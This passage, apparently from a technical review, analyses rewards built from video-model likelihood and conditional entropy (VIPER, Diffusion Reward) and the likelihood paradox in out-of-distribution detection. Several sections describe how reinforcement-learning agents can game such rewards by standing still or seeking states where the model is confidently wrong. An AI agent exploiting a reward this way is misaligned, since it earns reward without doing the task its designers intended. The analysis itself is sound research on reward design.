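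The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per colour value and the house numbers 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. An image has 3,072 colour values, so the log-likelihood of an unfamiliar house number was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of a photograph. Images of a single uniform colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per value.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which predicts an image piece by piece, much as VIPER's transformer does. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped either. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

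They trace the preference to the spread of the pixel values, which have about the same mean in both sets but vary less in the house numbers. Under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density is a constant minus x²/2. For data with mean 0, the subtracted term averages 0.5 if the variance is 1 but only 0.125 if the variance is 0.25, so the less varied data have a higher average log-density. In line with this, making images greyer raised their likelihood.

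In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) give a broader explanation, which is that simple images get high likelihoods. They scored 12 image sets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single uniform colour got the highest likelihoods and random noise got the lowest. When they averaged the noise over larger and larger blocks, its likelihood rose steadily. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's compressed file size and its log-likelihood was below −0.9.

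They therefore took the number of bits the model needs to encode an image and subtracted the number an ordinary lossless image compressor needs. The table compares the two scores for the Glow model. Each figure is the probability that the score ranks a random image from the other set as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 training image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Other image set | Likelihood alone | After subtracting compressed size |
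|---|---|---|
| Uniform colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction works very well for simple images and less well for photographs that resemble the training set. With PixelCNN++, a different model, it even lowered the TinyImageNet figure from 0.642 to 0.589.

VIPER scores each frame given earlier frames, so a plain background that was already visible adds little to the reward. The score depends more on how simple the change between frames is, and the simplest continuation is the same frame again. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports a related problem in a video predictor trained for likelihood, which had a repetition rate of 48.6%. Further training on the quality of whole videos reduced this to 9.9%. A likelihood reward could adapt the idea of Serrà and colleagues by subtracting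 the score of a simple model that predicts no movement, but VIPER does not do this.

### High density, low probability

These models almost never generate the unfamiliar images they score so highly. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest that the explanation is the same as for the coin. A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions with variance 1 in each has its highest density at the centre, where the log-density is about 1,536 higher than at a typical sample. Yet nearly all its samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, because there is far more volume at that distance.

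Their test compares the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of images with the average on the training data, and flags the batch if the difference is large in either direction. It detected several of the difficult cases, but the results varied greatly between models. A reward based on this score would no longer favour 1,000 heads, but it would still give the maximum reward to 600 heads followed by 400 tails, because that sequence has exactly the typical log-probability. A policy could likewise score well by offsetting improbable frames with very predictable ones.

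*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) shows how a model that fits its data well can still assign high density to images it would almost never generate. For example, a model in three dimensions could spread almost all its probability over a flat sheet and put one millionth of it along a thin thread elsewhere. If the sheet and the thread are each ten million times as long as they are thick, the density in the middle of the thread is about ten times that in the middle of the sheet, yet the model would generate a point on the thread only once in a million samples. The thread represents images that are simpler than the training data, meaning that they vary in fewer ways. This also explains why a model trained on house numbers doesn't assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images, which are more varied. If it did, the density over all those images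 would add up to a lot of probability, and the model would generate such images.

Their remedy accepts an image as familiar only if its density is high and the model also allows it to vary in many directions. This geometric test does not apply directly to VIPER, because VIPER's codes are discrete. But the PixelCNN that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers also predicted discrete values, so discrete outputs alone don't solve the problem.

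A generator rarely draws samples from a region with almost no probability, so such a region does little harm. But a policy earns the likelihood of whatever frame it reaches, however rarely the model would generate that frame. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) come closer to the policy's situation by searching for images with high density. They changed the sampling procedure of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, to favour dense regions. This produced blurry images or cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. In their CIFAR-10 test, none of 512 ordinary samples had a higher likelihood than the image found by the search. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their likelihood, and more blur raised it more.

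### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Later work has repeatedly confirmed the effect. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reproduces it in recordings of brain activity, where completely flat segments get the highest likelihoods. But the effect is not universal. It rarely appears in tabular data (data in rows and columns), as the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) indicates.

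Researchers still disagree about the cause. *SCOPED* (2025) and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) both rely on typicality. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also describes the opposing view, that the models estimate the density badly, a possibility that *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) had already raised. The evidence on whether stopping training early helps is also mixed. Nalisnick and colleagues saw no benefit, but *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models usually detect unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones.

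A better density estimate might not help. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a model that learns how common each breed of dog is may treat any dog as about 100 times more unusual than any cat, because dogs come in many breeds. Similarly, if experts can do a task in one standard way or in a hundred equally good variations, each variation gets a lower likelihood than the standard way. The paper also argues that typicality has similar problems to density.

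Some recent remedies use information beyond the likelihood. The method in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) distorts images more strongly the less they resemble a stored set of familiar ones. This lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar images relative to familiar ones. The method works even when the model receives only noise instead of the image, which suggests that much of its success comes from the comparison with stored images.

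The dispute matters less for designing a reward than it might seem, because a better video model would not fully fix the problem. An agent that maximizes likelihood picks heads every time, even though the coin's probabilities are exact.

### VIPER's own failures

Escontrela and colleagues report several failures from their experiments, most of them with a likely cause.

- On RLBench, policies rarely moved, because the video model gave stationary trajectories a high likelihood. The simulator runs at a high control frequency and the arm starts slowly in the demonstrations, so neighbouring frames probably looked almost the same. Using every fourth frame, both in training and when computing the reward, improved the results.
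- In Pong, the agent began to play erratically once the opponent scored. In all the expert videos the opponent's score stayed at zero, so the model had never seen another number there, and its rewards became noisier. Play was generally more stable when they hid the scoreboard.
- Without the exploration bonus, the policy's behaviour collapsed. Likelihood alone favours the most probable trajectory, and a policy that receives feedback at every step can settle too early on a mediocre solution. Of the weights they tried, giving the bonus equal weight worked well.
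- Agents often froze in one pose when a different kind of model supplied the reward. This model, based on a method called BYOL, predicts a single future instead of a distribution and pays the agent when its prediction error is small. It could not predict more than a few steps ahead, and a motionless agent is easy to predict.
- If the compression is too coarse, the codes can leave out important objects, such as the ball in the Atari game Breakout. The reward then can't depend on the ball at all.
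- If the model sees too few past frames, the agent becomes short-sighted. With no past frames, the reward depends only on how probable a single image is, and standing still in a familiar pose would be enough on many tasks.

Replacing the transformer with MaskGIT, which predicts many codes at once, also gave much worse results, possibly because its likelihoods are noisier. MaskGIT needed up to eight passes through the network per frame instead of one, which made training about 2.5 times slower.

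Skipping frames reduces the advantage of standing still over moving, but it may not be enough to get a stationary robot arm to move. Suppose the arm in the expert videos moves visibly in one frame out of ten, independently of earlier frames. The model gives "no change" a probability of 0.9, so the log-likelihood reward is −0.11 for standing still and −2.3 for moving. If the model sees every fourth frame, the probability of no change drops to 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and the rewards become −0.42 and −1.07. Standing still has the higher reward until the frames are at least seven steps apart. Real arms tend to keep moving once they start, and the model can learn this from past frames, so the incentive to stand still is probably strongest at the beginning.

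A different limitation of hiding the scoreboard is that the designer must know in advance which parts of the image don't matter. A robot's camera may show changing light, people walking past or a new object on the shelf, and it would be hard to mask all of these.

Escontrela and colleagues also warn that when the environment or the expert's behaviour is random, the agent may prefer states where the model is less uncertain, even if they are worse for the task. For example, experts might open the left and right drawers equally often. The right drawer always looks the same inside, but the left one holds objects in one of a hundred equally likely arrangements. With a perfect model, the reward for choosing either drawer is −0.69. The reward for then seeing the contents is 0 for the right drawer and −4.6 for the left, so the policy learns to open the right drawer even when the task needs something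 from the left. The −4.6 is the negative of the conditional entropy just before the left drawer opens, because the average likelihood reward equals the negative conditional entropy whenever outcomes follow the model's probabilities. A reward based directly on conditional entropy would therefore also favour the right drawer.

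## Computing a reward from conditional entropy

When outcomes follow the model's probabilities, as with the two drawers, the likelihood reward and the negative conditional entropy are equal on average. They differ when the agent does something the model assigned low probability, because only the likelihood reward depends on the frame that arrives.

*Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023; published at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024) turns conditional entropy into a reward for robots that see only camera images. (This is a different team from Huang, Block and colleagues, who studied best-of-N sampling.) The method, also called Diffusion Reward, learns from expert videos, as VIPER does, but uses a diffusion model instead of a transformer.

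### What drops out of the likelihood

Let q(x) be the true probability that the next frame is x, given the recent frames and the way the agent acts, and let p(x) be the model's probability. Adding and subtracting Σ q(x) ln q(x) splits the average likelihood reward into two parts:

Σ q(x) ln p(x) = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

H(q) is the entropy of what really happens, and the divergence KL(q‖p) measures the mismatch between what happens and what the model predicts. The entropy reward is

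Σ p(x) ln p(x) = −H(p),

which doesn't contain q at all.

If the model gives 99% to the drawer sliding open and 1% to it sticking, but the agent pulls so clumsily that it sticks half the time, the average likelihood reward is about −2.3. Of this, −0.7 comes from the entropy of the outcomes and −1.6 from the mismatch between the model's predictions and those outcomes. The entropy reward is still −0.06. The clumsy pull can lower it only later, once frames of the stuck drawer are part of the history. It then falls if the model's predictions from those frames are spread out, but not if the model is nearly certain that a stuck drawer stays shut.

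Losing the mismatch term can be an advantage. Suppose the experts always approach the handle from the left and the agent approaches it from the right. The likelihood reward penalizes every unexpected frame on the way, but the entropy reward doesn't as long as the model makes definite predictions from the new positions. Huang and colleagues developed the method partly because they had found that VIPER's reward dropped on expert videos outside its training data, even though the behaviour in them was just as good.

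The entropy reward also changes the incentive to stand still. In the earlier example of an arm that moves in one frame out of ten, the likelihood reward was −0.11 for standing still and −2.3 for moving. The entropy reward at that step is −0.33 for both. The agent may still prefer to stay motionless, but only if the model's predictions have lower entropy after a motionless history than during a movement.

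Dropping the mismatch term removes the only part of the likelihood reward that compared the model's predictions with what happened. A model whose confident predictions are wrong then gives the same reward as one whose confident predictions are right.

### The video model

In diffusion model training, a fixed procedure corrupts each real example in many small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to undo these steps. To generate something new, a sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, each time drawing a slightly cleaner version. The initial noise and the draws are random, so the results differ from run to run.

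Diffusion Reward uses VQ-Diffusion, introduced in *Vector Quantized Diffusion Model for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021). Like VIPER's transformer, VQ-Diffusion works on the codes of a VQ-GAN. It adds noise by replacing some codes with random ones and masking others. At each denoising step, the network gives a probability for every possible code at every position in the grid. Working on the whole grid at once prevents early mistakes from causing errors in later codes, which can happen with a transformer like VIPER's.

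Huang and colleagues first trained the VQ-GAN on the expert videos with an 8-by-8 grid and 1,024 possible codes, the same settings VIPER uses for visually simple environments. They then trained VQ-Diffusion to generate the 64 codes of a frame from the 128 codes of the two frames before it. In an earlier version of the paper, they defined the history as all past frames but still used only two, to save computation.

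Diffusion Reward uses a diffusion model because it predicted videos better than VideoGPT, the transformer behind VIPER. On videos of a real robot hand, the diffusion model scored 0.856 and VideoGPT scored 0.768 on a standard measure of similarity to the true frames, where 1 means identical. In simulation the scores were much closer, at 0.976 and 0.967.

### Scoring an imagined frame

To compute the reward, the diffusion model generates one or more possible next frames from the history. Each of these imagined frames gets a score that estimates its log-probability under the same model, and the average score estimates the negative conditional entropy. The formula needs five symbols:

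- z_c stands for the codes of the two past frames.
- z⁰ is an imagined frame, and z¹ to zᵀ are its noisier versions, with zᵀ pure noise. A denoising path runs from zᵀ to z⁰.
- p is the probability the model gives to a frame or a path.
- f is the probability that the noising procedure gives to a set of noisy versions of a frame. Huang and colleagues write q for this.
- M is the number of imagined frames.

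The reward before any rescaling is

r_ce = (1/M) Σ ln [ p(z⁰, z¹, …, zᵀ | z_c) / f(z¹, …, zᵀ | z⁰) ],

where the sum runs over the M imagined frames.

The ratio is needed because a diffusion model doesn't provide ln p(z⁰ | z_c) directly. VIPER's transformer does, so its entropy is easy to estimate by generating a few frames and averaging their log-probabilities. In a diffusion model, many denoising paths end in the same frame, and the frame's probability is the sum of those paths' probabilities. Even without masks, a single noisy version can take about 5 × 10^192 values (1,024⁶⁴), so there are too many paths for any computer to sum. If the model's denoising exactly reversed the noising, the ratio would equal p(z⁰ | z_c) for every path, and one path would be enough.

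In practice the reversal is inexact, which biases the entropy estimate. *Estimators of Entropy and Information via Inference in Probabilistic Models* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2022) derives the direction of this bias for models with hidden steps. If the noisy versions come from the noising procedure, the ratio is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, so the entropy estimate is too high and the reward too low. For example, if a frame's probability is 0.5 and two paths give ratios of 0.1 and 0.9, the mean ratio is 0.5, but the mean logarithm is −1.20 instead of −0.69.

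This is the bound that Huang and colleagues start from. In their reward, however, the whole path comes from the model, and the bias then has the opposite sign:

average of r_ce = −H(p) + KL(the model's paths to a frame ‖ the noising procedure's paths from it).

A divergence is never negative, so the reward is too high on average. Saad and colleagues combine both kinds of estimate to bound the true entropy from above and below, which would also be a way to check this reward. If the excess were the same for every history, the rescaling described below would cancel it. But a model trained only on expert videos may remove the noise less accurately when the history is unfamiliar, which would inflate the reward in the states where it should be low. Huang and colleagues list better estimates of the conditional entropy as future work.

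Their appendix gives a form that is easier to compute, in which the score of a path is a sum over its steps. With the signs that the bound requires, it is

ln p(z⁰ | z¹, z_c) − Σ KL_t − KL_end.

The sum runs from t = 2 to T. Each KL_t compares two distributions over the slightly cleaner version zᵗ⁻¹. The first follows from the noising procedure given the final frame z⁰, and the second is the model's prediction from only the noisy codes and the history. The divergence is large when the model still assigns substantial probability to many different frames. KL_end compares a fully corrupted frame with pure noise and should be close to zero.

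In their appendix, Huang and colleagues print plus signs before the divergences, presumably by mistake, so a reward built from it needs minus signs instead. Suppose the first term is −2 for a familiar history and −4 for an unfamiliar one, and the divergences add up to 8 and 40 respectively. The rewards are then −10 and −44 with minus signs but 6 and 36 with plus signs, which would give the agent more reward for the unfamiliar history.

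The step-by-step form equals the original formula on average only if the noisy versions come from the noising procedure. If they come from the model's paths instead, we no longer know whether the reward is too high or too low.

### One sample and ten steps

Huang and colleagues set M to 1, so their agent's reward depends on how probable a single imagined frame is under the model that generated it, rather than on a comparison of several imagined futures. This probability can still indicate how spread out the model's predictions are. If 100 frames are equally likely, each has a log-probability of −4.6. If one frame is almost certain, the model nearly always samples it, and its log-probability is close to 0.

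A single sample gives a noisy estimate when the possible frames have unequal probabilities. In the drawer example, the sample's log-probability is −0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and −4.6 in the remaining one. The average is the correct −0.06, but the standard deviation is 0.46. If each of the 64 codes in a frame independently had one likely value and one unlikely value with these probabilities, the average for the frame would be −3.6 with a standard deviation of 3.7. Averaging four samples would halve the standard deviation.

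A policy can't exploit this noise for long, because every visit to a state brings a new draw and the agent's estimates of future reward average over many visits. One overly high reward can still mislead the agent for a while, because the learning algorithm, DrQ-v2, stores up to a million past steps with their rewards and may train on the same step many times. Huang and colleagues think the randomness helps by encouraging exploration.

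The number of denoising steps can also affect the entropy. Huang and colleagues use a sampling method that skips steps and reaches a clean frame in 10. In *Improved Vector Quantized Diffusion Models*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2022) attribute many of VQ-Diffusion's poor images to its sampling. One fault they try to reduce is that, within a step, the sampler draws the code at each position independently of the others. Suppose the gripper will appear in one of two positions with equal probability, so the entropy is 0.69. If the sampler fills both positions in a single step, it produces four equally likely frames, including one with two grippers and one with none, and the entropy is 1.39. With more steps, the second position can depend on what the sampler has already put in the first.

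The number of steps therefore affects both the entropy and the speed, so a designer who changes it should also recompute the expert mean and standard deviation used for rescaling.

Entropy also doesn't measure how different two frames look. If ten codes in the background can each take either of two values that look almost the same, they add 6.9 to the entropy, while uncertainty about whether the gripper goes left or right adds 0.69. Generative diversity measured in pixels would rank the gripper's uncertainty higher. A good VQ-GAN may spend few codes on such background details, but the entropy formula doesn't ensure this.

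### The reward the agent receives

The size of r_ce varies a lot between tasks, partly because their objects and movements differ. Huang and colleagues therefore compute it for the expert videos, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

r̄_ce = (r_ce − expert mean) / expert standard deviation.

An average expert moment scores 0, and a moment one standard deviation more predictable scores 1. If the expert mean is −14 and the standard deviation is 5, the two histories above score 0.8 and −6. With an exact estimate, the highest possible score is 2.8, because the entropy of codes can't be negative. A policy can therefore score higher than the experts by finding situations that are easier to predict than theirs.

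The agent's full reward has two more parts:

r = (1 − α) · r̄_ce + α · r_rnd + β · r_sparse.

Here r_rnd is the RND bonus, and r_sparse is the sparse task reward, which is 1 when the environment registers success and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β are fixed.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Past frames in the history | 2 |
| Denoising steps | 10 |
| Imagined frames, M | 1 |
| Weight of the entropy reward, 1 − α | 0.05 (Pen task: 1) |
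| Weight of the RND bonus, α | 0.95 (Pen task: 0) |
| Weight of the sparse task reward, β | 1 |

In the Pen task, a robot hand turns a pen to a target orientation. Huang and colleagues switched off the RND bonus there because it can lead the hand to drop the pen.

In all the other tasks, the entropy reward has a weight of only 0.05. An example with invented values for the two histories above shows how the three parts interact. The RND bonus starts higher for the unfamiliar history, then falls as the agent visits both more often.

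| Situation | Entropy score | RND bonus | Sparse reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, early in training | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Unfamiliar, early in training | −6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.365 |
| Familiar, later | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Unfamiliar, later | −6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.205 |
| Unfamiliar, later, with success | −6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.795 |

The first total, for example, is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.325. Early on, the RND bonus outweighs the entropy reward and draws the agent towards the unfamiliar situation. The bonus shrinks during training, but the entropy reward doesn't, because the video model stays fixed. The familiar situation therefore has the higher total later on. The balance depends on the weights, the scale of the RND bonus and how fast the bonus declines.

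The agent always receives the reward for true success, even when the video model's predictions are very uncertain. With a weight of 0.05, the entropy score would have to rise by 20 expert standard deviations in a single step to match one success. The full reward is therefore much harder to exploit than the entropy reward alone, and an agent's success with the full reward is only indirect evidence about the entropy reward.

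Small rewards can still add up. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Huang and colleagues use, an agent that stays one standard deviation above the expert average indefinitely receives 0.05 at each step, for a discounted total of 5. That is more than a single success reward, but far less than the 100 it would receive by staying in a success state that gives the reward at every step. A designer who combines these rewards should therefore check whether the success reward is given once or at every step.

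In the Pen task the protection is weaker, because a success adds only one standard deviation of the entropy score to the reward. With the values in the table, a success in the unfamiliar situation would receive −6 + 1 = −5, less than the 0.8 for a failure in the familiar one.

The entropy reward is also delayed. In Huang and colleagues' printed algorithm, the reward stored with the action at time k depends on frames k − 2 and k − 1, both of which the agent had seen before it acted. The action produces frame k + 1, which first enters the history used for the reward at time k + 2. DrQ-v2 adds up three steps of actual reward before relying on its estimate of the rest, which is just enough to include the reward at k + 2. A likelihood reward on the new frame would reflect the action immediately.

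### Data and computing time

Huang and colleagues trained one video model for MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with a gripper, and another for Adroit, a set for a simulated robot hand. For MetaWorld, they used scripted controllers to produce 20 expert videos for each of seven tasks (5,039 frames in total). For Adroit, they used policies trained with another reinforcement-learning method to produce 50 videos for each of three tasks (3,346 frames). The videos contain no actions, rewards or task labels. Trained models for both are available under the MIT licence in tauhuang's *diffusion_reward* repository on Hugging Face.

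This is less video than VIPER's 50 to 100 episodes per task. Huang and colleagues report that performance on Adroit's Hammer task was still good with 10 videos. The agent's own practice requires far more data, with a budget of 3 million interactions for each Adroit task. The sparse reward also requires a way to detect success, which a simulator provides but a real robot's environment may not.

Generating an imagined frame at every step slows training moderately. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Adroit's Door task with a single NVIDIA A40 graphics processor, reinforcement learning took 9.7 hours with Diffusion Reward, 8.8 with VIPER and 7.6 with the sparse reward alone. These times don't include training the video model. Diffusion Reward processed 86.4 frames per second with one imagined frame per step and 45.9 with four. Using four frames halves the noise in the reward, but the same 3 million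 interactions would take about 18 hours, nearly twice as long.

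## When low diversity means a familiar state, and when it does not

The entropy reward measures how concentrated the video model's predictions are, which is not the same as how expert-like the agent's behaviour is. The argument that connects the two has four steps:

1. Training concentrates the model's predictions for histories like those in its data.
2. For unfamiliar histories, the predictions stay spread out.
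3. The data contain only expert videos, so a familiar history is an expert-like one.
4. An agent in an expert-like situation deserves reward.

Each step is plausible but has exceptions. The exceptions to the claim about unfamiliar histories matter most, because a policy can raise its reward by reaching unfamiliar situations where the predictions happen to be concentrated.

### Four predictions and their rewards

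Suppose only four next frames are possible. The table gives the model's probabilities for them in four situations.

| Situation | Predicted probabilities | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one clear continuation | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | High, as intended |
| Familiar fork with two good options | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.69 | Too low |
| Unfamiliar, spread-out prediction | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | Low, as intended |
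| Unfamiliar, confident wrong prediction | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | Too high |

The agent gets 0.52 less reward at the fork than for the clear continuation, although the expert videos cover both. It gets the same reward for the confident wrong prediction as for the confident correct one. Rescaling the reward can't fix this, because any formula that uses only the entropy must give these two predictions the same reward.

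Rewards that are too high do more harm here than rewards that are too low. Once the agent starts towards one of the two options at the fork, the history shows which one it is and the entropy falls, so the loss of 0.52 occurs only once, though an agent might learn to wait in front of the fork to avoid it. But an agent can stay in a state with a confident wrong prediction and collect the false reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there indefinitely gives a total discounted reward 122 higher than staying in the state with the spread-out prediction.

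Measuring diversity by the distance between samples would make the fork look even less familiar. If the gripper is equally likely to go left or right, the entropy is 0.69 however far apart the two positions are, but the distance between the generated frames grows as the positions move apart. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, chose entropy over variance for this reason, since a robot that may pick up any of three objects produces very different actions even in successful runs.

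Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026) encountered the fork problem in *STAPO*, which trains language-model agents to do simulated household chores and web shopping. In a state with many sensible actions, entropy is high even if nothing is wrong. They therefore take each step's entropy, subtract the average over other steps in the same state, and divide by the standard deviation. Steps with unusual values tended to have worse outcomes than others from the same state. A video reward could use this correction for forks if the agent returns to the same states often enough. The correction wouldn't detect a confident wrong prediction that recurs on every visit, because the average entropy for that state would be just as low.

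### What training does to the entropy

The average log-likelihood of the training videos depends on the entropy of the real continuations and on how far the model's predicted distribution is from the real one. Training can reduce only that difference. Even a perfect model's predictions are therefore as spread out as the continuations in the data, so predictions from a familiar history have low entropy only when the future is predictable.

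Many details in a video can't be predicted from the past frames. *Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to map where the next frame is uncertain. Typical uncertain regions are moving textures, and surfaces that come into view when something in front of them moves away. *Vid2World* (2025) gives an example from the shooting game CS:GO. Samples generated from the same past frames and player actions, including a command to switch weapons, show weapons of various shapes and colours because the second weapon isn't visible in the past frames. Diffusion Reward's model receives no actions, so what the expert will do next is also uncertain.

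Outside the training data, the prediction is an extrapolation, as with a success classifier, and training does not guarantee that entropy rises there. Entropy may rise in some unfamiliar states and not in others, so this has to be tested empirically.

### Diversity on expert and random behaviour

Huang and colleagues tested the link on seven MetaWorld tasks. They measured how much the generated frames differed for expert trajectories and for trajectories in which some or all of the actions were random. LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features, is larger when images look less alike. The table also gives SSIM, a similarity score, so lower values mean more diversity.

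| Random actions | LPIPS distance | Standard deviation of LPIPS | SSIM similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (expert) | 0.0171 | 0.0166 | 0.941 |
| 25% | 0.0371 | 0.0304 | 0.901 |
| 50% | 0.0421 | 0.0297 | 0.894 |
| 75% | 0.0645 | 0.0370 | 0.844 |
| 100% | 0.0597 | 0.0364 | 0.829 |

Generated frames differed least on expert trajectories, and the distance more than doubled when a quarter of the actions were random. It kept rising with more randomness, except that LPIPS was slightly lower when all actions were random than when 75% were. This reversal may be noise, since SSIM doesn't show it. It may also occur because an arm moving entirely at random stays near its starting pose, which appears in every expert video.

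The standard deviations are large, at 57% to 97% of the means. If they describe individual steps and the values are roughly normally distributed, a step from a trajectory with 25% random actions has higher diversity than an expert step in about 72% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. For fully random behaviour, the figure is about 86%. Diversity therefore separates whole trajectories much better than single steps, but the agent receives its reward at every step.

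The expert trajectories in this test were also part of the training data, so the table doesn't separate the effect of expert behaviour from the effect of training on those exact videos. Jerky motion could also contribute. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, found that fast motion raises the spread of a video model's predictions. They trained a model on 200 simulated control tasks and had it predict the next frame several times from the same past and the same action. The variance of these predictions, divided by the amount of motion in the scene, was a good indicator of error. Its rank correlation with the quality of the predicted videos was about 0.80 in absolute value over 9,000 held-out sequences. This is the best support for the claim about unfamiliar histories, but the sequences came from tasks in the training data, and the result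 required a correction for motion that Diffusion Reward doesn't make.

### Expert videos the model has not seen

Huang and colleagues also compared the entropy and likelihood rewards on MetaWorld expert videos outside the training distribution, computing each reward with both the diffusion model and VideoGPT. The likelihood reward was noticeably lower than on familiar expert videos, but the entropy reward stayed near its familiar level, especially with the diffusion model.

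This result is desirable, since new but competent behaviour should keep its reward. But it also means that entropy hardly rose on videos outside the training distribution, so low entropy is not a reliable sign of familiarity. The result also suggests that the model was making confident wrong predictions. If the average likelihood reward is lower than the entropy reward from the same model, the actual frames were less probable under the model than its own samples. The excess reward is harmless on expert videos, because the behaviour deserves a high reward anyway, but the same confidence after an unfamiliar mistake would give the mistake a high reward too.

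The only non-expert videos in the comparison had 25% random actions. This is a mild test, because random actions don't keep repeating whatever has earned reward, as a policy in training does. In Adroit, the diffusion model gave suboptimal behaviour higher rewards than VideoGPT did. Huang and colleagues suggest that the larger number of possible movements and the more varied scenes may be responsible. On 15 MetaWorld tasks absent from the training data, the entropy reward still tended to be higher for better trajectories, but the differences were smaller than on the training tasks.

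### Spread as a detector of unfamiliar images

Research on detecting out-of-distribution images tests more broadly whether a diffusion model's predictions spread out on unfamiliar inputs. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to an image and uses the model to estimate the variance among the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Its score sums that variance over the few directions where it is largest. The evidence is indirect because this score measures the spread of guesses about the image itself, whereas Diffusion Reward uses the spread of guesses about the next frame.

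Their theoretical argument starts from the denoising error. On familiar images, a perfect model's average error equals the average spread of its guesses. On unfamiliar images, its error is higher than that of a model trained on such images, and they take the excess as a sign of greater spread. But error and spread are equal only on familiar images, because on an unfamiliar one the model's guesses can be close together but far from the truth.

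Diversity can be low on an unfamiliar state even when the model's probabilities are exact. Suppose the training data consist of the numbers −1 and +1, equally often, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A perfect model's guesses have an average variance of 0.07 for an input of −1 or +1. For an input of 0, the variance rises to 0.36 because either number could have produced the noisy value, so the spread correctly marks 0 as unfamiliar. But for an input of 3, the variance is less than one millionth, because the model returns +1 with near certainty, even though that is wrong by 2.

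*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves a result for a case like the input 0. The training data lie on two parallel sheets, and the unfamiliar data lie on the plane midway between them. With enough noise, the model reconstructs the unfamiliar points more accurately than the familiar ones, so reconstruction error is misleading. The spread is still larger for the unfamiliar points, because the model can't tell which sheet a noisy point came from. The theorem covers only unfamiliar inputs that lie between familiar ones. It doesn't cover the input 3, which lies beyond them and has a lower spread than the training data.

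In practice, results vary between datasets. The figures below are ranking probabilities, like those earlier for Glow, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CelebA contains photographs of faces. The last column is for DUO, which combines reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | EigenScore, original | EigenScore, rerun by Javid and colleagues | DUO |
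|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CelebA | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.825 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.700 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | 0.869 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

Spread distinguishes house numbers from CIFAR-10 images far better than likelihood does, with 0.825 for EigenScore against 0.083 for Glow. But a model trained on CIFAR-100 barely distinguishes faces from CIFAR-100 photographs, and in the rerun its guesses tended to be more concentrated on the faces. Shoushtari and colleagues also got figures between 0.43 and 0.59 for this pair when they varied the settings. These tests use fixed sets of images, whereas a policy that minimizes spread would search for the unfamiliar images on which the detector fails.

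Computing time is another obstacle. On an A100 graphics processor, scoring one image at a time takes 9.48 seconds per image with EigenScore and 0.28 seconds with DUO. At those speeds, scoring the 3 million interactions of an Adroit run would take about 329 days with EigenScore and 10 days with DUO.

*SCOPED* uses a score that takes less computation, needing only one pass through the network and one derivative calculation in the simplest case. The paper also applies the score to robotic control, where it detected differences between reward functions and between training regimes. Like the typicality test, it can flag a score for being unusually low. An entropy reward could likewise be highest at the experts' typical entropy, but it would still reward a confident wrong prediction too highly if its entropy was typical.

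### Where false confidence comes from

In a video model, low entropy on an unfamiliar history can have several causes.

**Static scenes.** In most videos, most of the picture stays the same between frames, so copying the last frame is a good prediction even for objects absent from the training data. Hansen and Wang use a repeated last frame as their baseline and note that it can be surprisingly hard to beat. If the agent knocks something over and then holds still, the model may confidently predict that the scene will stay unchanged. The prediction would be correct, but the agent would collect reward for doing nothing.

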